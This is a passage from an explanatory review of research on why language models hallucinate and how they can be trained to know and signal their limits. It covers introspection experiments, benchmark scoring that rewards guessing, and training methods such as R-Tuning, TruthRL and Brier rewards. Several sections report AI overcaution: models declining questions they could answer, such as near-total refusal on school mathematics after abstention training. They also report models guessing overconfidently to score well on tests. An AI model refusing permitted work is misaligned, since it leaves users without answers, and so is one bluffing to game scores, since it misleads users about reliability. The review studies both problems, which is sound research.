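The results don't directly contradict *Looking Inward*, because Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. Jack Lindsey reads the two studies together as evidence that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but not as evidence that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. Neither study tested whether the signal distinguishes the model's errors from its right answers, which matters more for reducing hallucinations than the signal's source.

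### Detecting an injected concept

Jack Lindsey tried a more direct approach. He changed a model's internal state and checked whether the model reported the change. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern while it was processing the prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

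At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. The injected patterns produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no", so they did not simply make it agree with everything.

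The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognized the injection. He also warns that even when a response correctly detects and names the injected thought, much of the rest, such as a description of how the thought feels, may be invented.

Later work supports the detection result but weakens the claim that models can identify what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the experiment in large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no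 false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when models acted as their usual assistant character, so the researchers attribute the ability largely to post-training. Lindsey co-wrote this second paper, so it is not an independent replication.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to detecting an error. He showed a model an unrelated sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted "bread" as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the answer an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into its earlier activations, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the answer as intended and make up a reason for it. The model was therefore comparing the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. Such a check can detect a word that someone else inserted, but not a false answer that the model itself was about to give.

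### Acting on confidence

Injected patterns never occur in ordinary use. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead tested whether models act on the uncertainty they already have. He adapted methods from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when unsure. His tests likewise rely on a model's behavior rather than its self-reports.

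In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible. It first sees how well the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it kept those it had got right and passed the others to the teammate. He tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on scientific and general factual questions, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

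Many models were only slightly more likely to decline questions they had got wrong than questions they had got right. After Ackerman removed the influence of visible cues, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. One reason is that the models' own uncertainty was a weak guide to whether they were right. The probability a model gave its chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.5 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Decisions followed this uncertainty somewhat more closely than correctness, with correlations of up to almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

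Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used the option well enough for the team to beat its better member working alone. It did so on two of the question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member. Some models rarely passed a question to their teammate, even when the record showed that the teammate was always right, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. Ackerman suspects that post-training is responsible.

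Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the first answer had only been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of the other strategies he considered, such as guessing at random, could explain the results on both multiple-choice sets. The models that did well in this game were not generally those that did well at delegating, so predicting an answer and knowing whether to answer seem to be separate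 abilities.

In the Delegate Game, models often relied on how difficult a question looked. Ackerman asked them what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the visible cues, these estimates often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as the models' own past results did. Some cues were misleading. For example, several models tended to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. A model that judges by appearances will decline some questions it could answer, and will answer others because they look easy or, as with Karpathy, because the name is familiar.

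## How tests and post-training came to reward guessing, 2025

Ackerman suspected that post-training had made OpenAI's models too ready to answer. In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue more specifically that developers tune and select models for high scores on tests, and that nearly all the important tests reward guessing.

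Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than declining. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because it still gains by guessing whenever the search turns up nothing conclusive.

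OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard. Kalai and colleagues give these results:

| Response | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. Per hundred questions, it gave two more right answers than the GPT-5 model and 49 more wrong ones, so a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The GPT-5 model doesn't seem to know less than o4-mini. It got more questions right when the questions included the scoring rules, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument that appeared in *Nature*.

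The comparison doesn't show that test scores made o4-mini guess, and OpenAI acknowledges in its article that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is indirect. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so a change that reduces errors but lowers accuracy by two points may never reach users.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to find out how common this kind of scoring is, and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Eight of the ten came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine several tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields.

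The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language-model graders can also encourage bluffing because they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

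The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and most test mathematics, programming, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions. Few include questions about the kind of obscure fact that leads to hallucinations, such as a person's birthday. The argument works only if models that learn to always attempt an answer in mathematics and programming also do so on these questions. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

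### Making wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

This is above zero when *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test should set *k* ÷ (1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

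*k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. One that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The 2026 version has 3.) A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and *t* points for declining, where *t* is the threshold written as a decimal.

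The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues add two suggestions to this old idea. The first is to state the penalty in the question itself, which they later call an "open rubric". Different uses call for different penalties, and if the test states the penalty, a single model can do best under each one by adjusting how often it declines to answer. The paper calls this ability behavioral calibration. Researchers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers under several penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

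The second suggestion is to apply such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test has little influence if hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

### Trying out a stated penalty

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four leading models from 2025. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows the results per hundred questions when the prompt contained nothing about scoring. The number of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its published score with a one-point penalty.

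| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which rose from 5 points per hundred questions to 28.

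Stating a one-point penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard. It raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, GPT-5's from 5 to 18, Claude's from 7 to 14 and Gemini's from 43 to 46, so the models could evidently be more selective than they were by default. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

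Instructions can also make a model guess more. When the prompt told Claude to make its best guess because errors carried no penalty, its correct answers rose from 37 to 46 per hundred. Its usual caution had led it to withhold some correct answers.

### What post-training does to calibration

Test scores influence which model a developer releases, while post-training changes the model's probabilities directly. In an early sign of this effect, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output.

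The example of the television station shows why this can happen. Suppose a model gives three stations probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and each station is right that often across similar questions. Pretraining favours these probabilities because any others would predict the text less well. Now suppose further training gives the model one point for each right answer. If the model keeps sampling in these proportions, it scores an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 points per question. If it always names the first station, it averages 0.6. This training therefore pushes the model to name the first station every time, as if it were certain, although that answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

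In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested how widely this happens. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in its most common answer. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

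When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with under a billion weights. Many of the post-trained versions were not, and they were typically overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. This suggests that only particular kinds of post-training harm calibration. Fine-tuning on examples still favours calibrated probabilities because it uses the same objective as pretraining, whereas DPO uses an objective that does not.

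Base models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but they were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although it made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining can calibrate a model's answers only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up with each one. A model can do this when asked for a capital city, but usually not for a long calculation. In their tests, Qwen models that could easily learn to predict their own final answers were also better calibrated.

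These results concern calibration, not discrimination, which is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If post-training raised a model's confidence in every answer but kept their ranking, a higher threshold for answering would restore the lost caution. The station example is more worrying, because a model that gives the same answer every time looks equally certain whether its confidence before post-training was 60% or 99%. Methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, would then be less useful for distinguishing the two cases.

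Human preferences may add to the problem. Raters who compare two responses often can't check the facts, and a definite answer can seem more helpful than an admission of ignorance. A model trained on such judgements would learn to sound sure. However, training on human preferences, including by direct preference optimization (DPO), has reduced some hallucinations, such as repeating common misconceptions.

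### Do reasoning models decline less?

Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding right answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check. This resembles the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize, so these models should be especially likely to guess.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, studied this at Meta. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones fall into six groups:

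- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

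A model counted as abstaining on an unanswerable question if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human graders on 88% of a sample.

Among the 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknown facts to nearly zero on a medical one. Size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

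To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. They often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but it abstained just as often on one mathematics set and less often on another.

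The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A model could note that a detail was missing and then give a definite number anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but don't use this self-knowledge to abstain when it can't.

Evidence that rewards are responsible comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved after fine-tuning on examples and again after DPO, except on questions with missing context. It then worsened after the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. DPO had made Mistral more overconfident, but that is consistent with Tülu's improvement, because a model can decline more questions and still be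 too sure of the answers it gives.

AbstentionBench provides only limited evidence about hallucination. Most of its unanswerable questions could not be answered by anyone, however knowledgeable. A model can notice that a dog's weight is missing by reading carefully, but it has to judge its own memory to decline to give an obscure birthday. The set-up may also have hurt the reasoning models, because the software cut off their reasoning after 4,096 tokens and forced a final answer. DeepSeek's model also learned by imitating the reasoning of the larger R1, so the rewards affected it only indirectly.

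Reasoning doesn't consistently make OpenAI's models guess. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may have used their reasoning to recognize what they didn't know. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed results when they varied how much o1 reasoned. Among later reasoning models, o4-mini declined 1% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. How a model is trained therefore seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

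### Models released in 2026

AbstentionBench covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and the *Nature* experiment covers models from 2025. The evidence for 2026 is more scattered. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and fully declined at most 6%. The website Live in the Future interpreted the *Nature* paper as explaining why such a result was structurally inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues hold the opposite view.

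At least one leading model of 2026 still had a strong tendency to guess. But the best net score on AA-Omniscience has risen sharply since late 2025, which suggests that other developers have moved away from guessing, so it is no longer safe to assume that all leading models share this tendency.

### Would different scoring help?

Penalizing wrong answers gives developers a reason to build models with better self-knowledge, but doesn't provide a method. Under a three-point penalty, the model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time does best by declining every question, for a score of zero. The model that is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest can answer only the first half. Out of 100 questions, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 45 − 15 = 30. Kalai and colleagues reply that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A model that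 knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. They accept that a model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it has to judge whether it knows enough. Hallucinations are most likely in cases like this.

Even a model that could judge its own answers might lose users if it often declined to answer. People may prefer a chatbot that always answers, particularly if they rarely discover its mistakes. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% refusal rate on SimpleQA overstates the problem, because the test's questions were chosen to be hard, and everyday questions would lead to fewer refusals. But when a company makes its model more cautious, users see each refusal immediately, while the benefit of avoiding errors is harder for them to see.

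The *Nature* paper acknowledges that stating the penalty creates its own problem. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. It would then do well on the new tests without becoming more reliable in ordinary use, where people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Tests that leave the penalty unstated are closer to real conversations, but someone then has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined also leaves no place for a useful answer such as "I would guess 1998".

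Developers may also ignore the new scores. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, notes that hallucination benchmarks have not been widely adopted. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the established tests, but a developer whose model leads on accuracy has little reason to publish a score that makes the model look worse.

So far, penalties for wrong answers have appeared mainly in new tests. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider this kind of "net score" arguably better than plain accuracy, though the threshold won't suit every use. Their 2026 survey still found that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. SimpleQA records refusals separately from errors, but developers often report only its accuracy, which its creators did not intend.

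## Training models to decline when they do not know, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tried several ways of training models to decline when they don't know the answer. This training is useful only if the model declines mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong, including questions on topics the training didn't cover.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example questions and answers can work against the goal of having models decline when they do not know. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on details that pretraining covered poorly makes a model's answers more informative but less accurate on new tasks.

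### Adding "I am unsure" to the training examples

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, changed the examples to match what the model already knew:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the reference answers. Questions it got right go in a "certain" set and the others in an "uncertain" set.
3. After each reference answer, they add a question asking whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
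4. They fine-tune the model on these examples.

For instance, if the model gave 28.0 as the energy content of coal coke, the new example would contain the right figure, 24.8, followed by "I am unsure". The method therefore still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can cause hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later studies often replace it with "I don't know".

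The R-Tuning paper tested three models with 3 to 13 billion weights. After R-Tuning, the models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary fine-tuned models were on all questions. This comparison favors R-Tuning because it leaves out the questions its models declined. Average precision is a fairer measure. It ranks all the answers by confidence and is high when the correct ones come first. The table gives average precision on topics absent from the training questions. ParaRel consists of short factual questions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

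| Model | ParaRel: R-Tuning | ParaRel: ordinary tuning | MMLU: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, and only the largest model gained much. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so better self-knowledge may not explain all of these gains.

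Zhang and colleagues also trained models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth. R-Tuning again had the higher average precision, and the researchers concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later research showing that models trained this way struggle to transfer what they learned about abstaining to other subjects.

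A variant of R-Tuning sorted the questions without using the reference answers. The model answered each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers got the label "unsure". This generally produced higher average precision than checking one answer against the reference. A single answer is a noisy test, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled "unsure".

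### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model as it was before training, so even with better sorting they can become wrong as the model trains. If the model learns the energy content of coke from the example above, "I am unsure" is no longer the right reply. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts labeled as known.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in four factual tests fell from 32.1% to 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples from one of them. Labels recording what the original model knew would have been wrong for many of the questions it could no longer answer.

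Wei and colleagues also tested fixed labels in reinforcement learning. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. On these questions, the model earned a point for declining and lost one for any other response, even a right answer. Adding this rule to their usual rewards reduced right answers from 44.4% to 42.1% and left wrong ones at about 19%. They blame the labels, which stayed the same as the model's knowledge changed. The extra reward for declining may also have contributed.

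### Three rewards instead of two

The usual rewards in TruthRL need no such labels. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. During training, the model gives several responses to the same question, and the software compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

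Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. It responds to a question eight times, giving two right answers, five wrong ones and one refusal. The average reward is (2 − 5) ÷ 8 = −0.375. The refusal scored above that average, so training makes the model more likely to decline. If the model later learns the fact and gives five right answers, two wrong ones and one refusal, the average rises to +0.375, and training makes it less likely to decline the same question. The switch happens when right answers start to outnumber wrong ones, which matches the 50% confidence threshold for answering on a test that deducts one point for a wrong answer.

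When training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, a refusal earns the same −1 as a wrong answer. Models trained this way soon almost never declined to answer.

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual test, and evaluated them on CRAG and three other tests. The table shows averages over the four tests when the models had no documents to consult. Attempted accuracy is calculated from the published averages. This version of R-Tuning replaces the answer with "I don't know" on questions where all 256 samples were wrong.

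| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37.3% |
| Llama, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Llama, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
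| Qwen, two rewards | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen, three rewards | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

R-Tuning made Llama decline three times as often without raising its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Randomly discarding the original Llama's answers until it was wrong on 33.5% of questions would have left it right on about 20%, which is almost the same result. R-Tuning did make Llama somewhat more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones, since ordinary fine-tuning left it right on 24.8% of questions and wrong on 75.2%. But fine-tuning had reduced the number of right answers so much that this selectivity only made up for the loss.

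The three-reward models were much more selective than the two-reward models. Llama gave 68% fewer wrong answers and 16% fewer right ones, and for Qwen the reductions were 82% and 35%. Attempted accuracy rose well above the original model's on each of the four tests, so the models weren't just declining everything in the hardest test. They had trained on only one of the tests, which suggests that the skill carried over to new questions, although all four tests consist of questions with short factual answers.

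With documents in the prompt, the three-reward Llama declined to answer 84.5% of the hard CRAG questions, those that almost none of the methods got right, compared with 24% of all CRAG questions. Most of the other methods answered nearly all the hard questions and got them wrong.

### Too many refusals

The size of the reward for declining determines how cautious the model becomes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns *r*, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* on CRAG, again with documents in the prompt:

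| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it to 75% removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers but also removed 6.1 points of right ones. Even a model with good judgement should lose more right answers than wrong ones at this step, because the extra questions it declines should be those it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues describe the result as excessive abstention, but it might be acceptable in pharmacy, where a wrong answer can harm a patient.

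Refusals on questions a model can easily answer are harder to defend. The original Llama solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. Fine-tuning on short answers probably caused part of the drop, since the model with ordinary fine-tuning solved only 16.3%. The three-reward model solved 84.6%, got 12.7% wrong and declined 2.7%, so it had not learned to decline everything unfamiliar.

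Over-refusal remained a concern in 2026. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), fine-tuning a model to abstain can leave it either too cautious or still prone to hallucinate. The paper proposes choosing the training examples by the model's internal beliefs. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues argue that linking uncertainty directly to refusal during training makes models too conservative. They train a model to draft an answer, generate a question that tests the answer, and check whether its replies are consistent. This builds a form of chain-of-verification into the model, so the approach may share that method's weakness on facts the model never learned.

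Tests can reveal over-refusal by including questions that the model should answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts, so a model that declined every prompt would score 50%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

TruthRL builds a single threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to answer every question and state a confidence, so that users or developers can choose their own threshold. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

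*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, applied here as a penalty to each answer. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 × *q*² = (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24

The term (*q* − 0.6)² is zero when the model's stated confidence is 60% and positive otherwise. The expected penalty is 0.24 at 60%, 0.25 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.40 at 100%, so it is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right.

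The penalty also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right. If two calibrated models are both right 60% of the time, one that always states 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.24 per question. One that states 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest averages 0.09 on the first half and 0.21 on the second, or 0.15 overall.

The point for a right answer is also essential, because without it a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero. With the point added, a model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of *p*², where *p* is its chance of being right. This average rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

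Not every penalty for poor calibration has this property. Logarithmic scoring also encourages honest confidence, but its penalty can exceed the one point given for a right answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 points, less than the zero it could get by giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence. In a simple guessing game with five options, a model trained with logarithmic scoring gave invalid answers almost every time, while one trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time. But on real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse into invalid answers and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

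### What the Brier penalty changed

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones from two-thirds of the prompts. They trained one copy with the Brier penalty and the other with rewards for accuracy alone. The table compares the two copies on HotpotQA and on tests not used in training.

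| Test | Accuracy: without → with penalty | AUROC: without → with | Calibration error, in points: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 37 → 3 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.50 → 0.73 | 38 → 6 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 88 → 34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% → 91.3% | 0.50 → 0.73 | 9 → 30 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 39.5% → 41.5% | 0.50 → 0.55 | 60 → 16 |
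| Average of six new tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 46 → 21 |

The copy trained for accuracy alone gave a confidence near 100% for almost every answer, so its confidence carried no information. The penalty made the confidence useful, with little or no loss of accuracy. Discrimination improved on every test in the table, including those with no documents in the prompt. Calibration got worse on CommonsenseQA, but only because that test is so easy that a model that gives near-100% confidence is usually right.

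The improvement was smallest on the hardest questions. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, the AUROC of 0.60 was only a little better than chance. The model's Brier score there was 0.24, whereas stating 12% for every answer would have scored better, at about 0.11. For example, Annick Bricaud received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. When asked who received it, the accuracy-only copy named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the copy trained with the penalty named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. The second name was also wrong, but the low confidence would have given a user a reason to check it. The written explanation was less trustworthy, because the model claimed that the society's website didn't list the winner, although it had no access to the website.

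Some of the information behind these scores was already in the model. On HotpotQA, the accuracy-only copy's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the trained confidence, so training there mainly taught the model to report something it could already compute. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, those probabilities were no better than chance, perhaps because the model had settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. Training clearly helped on these two tests, but the comparison can't show whether it created new self-knowledge or made existing self-knowledge easier to report.

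Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a separate reward for declining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 on the new tests, compared with 0.68 for the model trained with the Brier penalty. They suggest that a reward for declining teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. Such a reward can also stop the model from attempting hard questions during training, so it doesn't learn to solve them. Their reward for declining differs from TruthRL's, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two methods.

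The gains extended to OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, whose average AUROCs on the new tests rose from 0.53 to 0.65 and from 0.62 to 0.71. But after another version of the training, which used mathematics problems and began with supervised training on 500 examples, the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after training for accuracy alone. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the lost accuracy was due to formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

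### Practising on things that do not exist

Labels based on a model's right and wrong answers tie what the model learns to particular facts. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training models on terms that don't exist. They selected 676 invented terms that did not appear in three search engines or in a large collection of training text, and generated questions that paired them with real terms. A good answer explains the real term and states that the invented one doesn't seem to exist. No model can have learned a fact about an invented term, so the labels don't depend on the model and can't go out of date.

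Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel fine-tuned four models, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with 100 combinations of training settings. They ran each combination twice, once with only ordinary examples and once with about 13% of them replaced by questions about real and invented terms, for a total of 800 runs. The table shows the median change due to the replacement, in percentage points. FActScore measures the share of claims in a model's longer factual texts that a reference source supports.

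| Model | Invented-term test | FActScore | MMLU (general knowledge) | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
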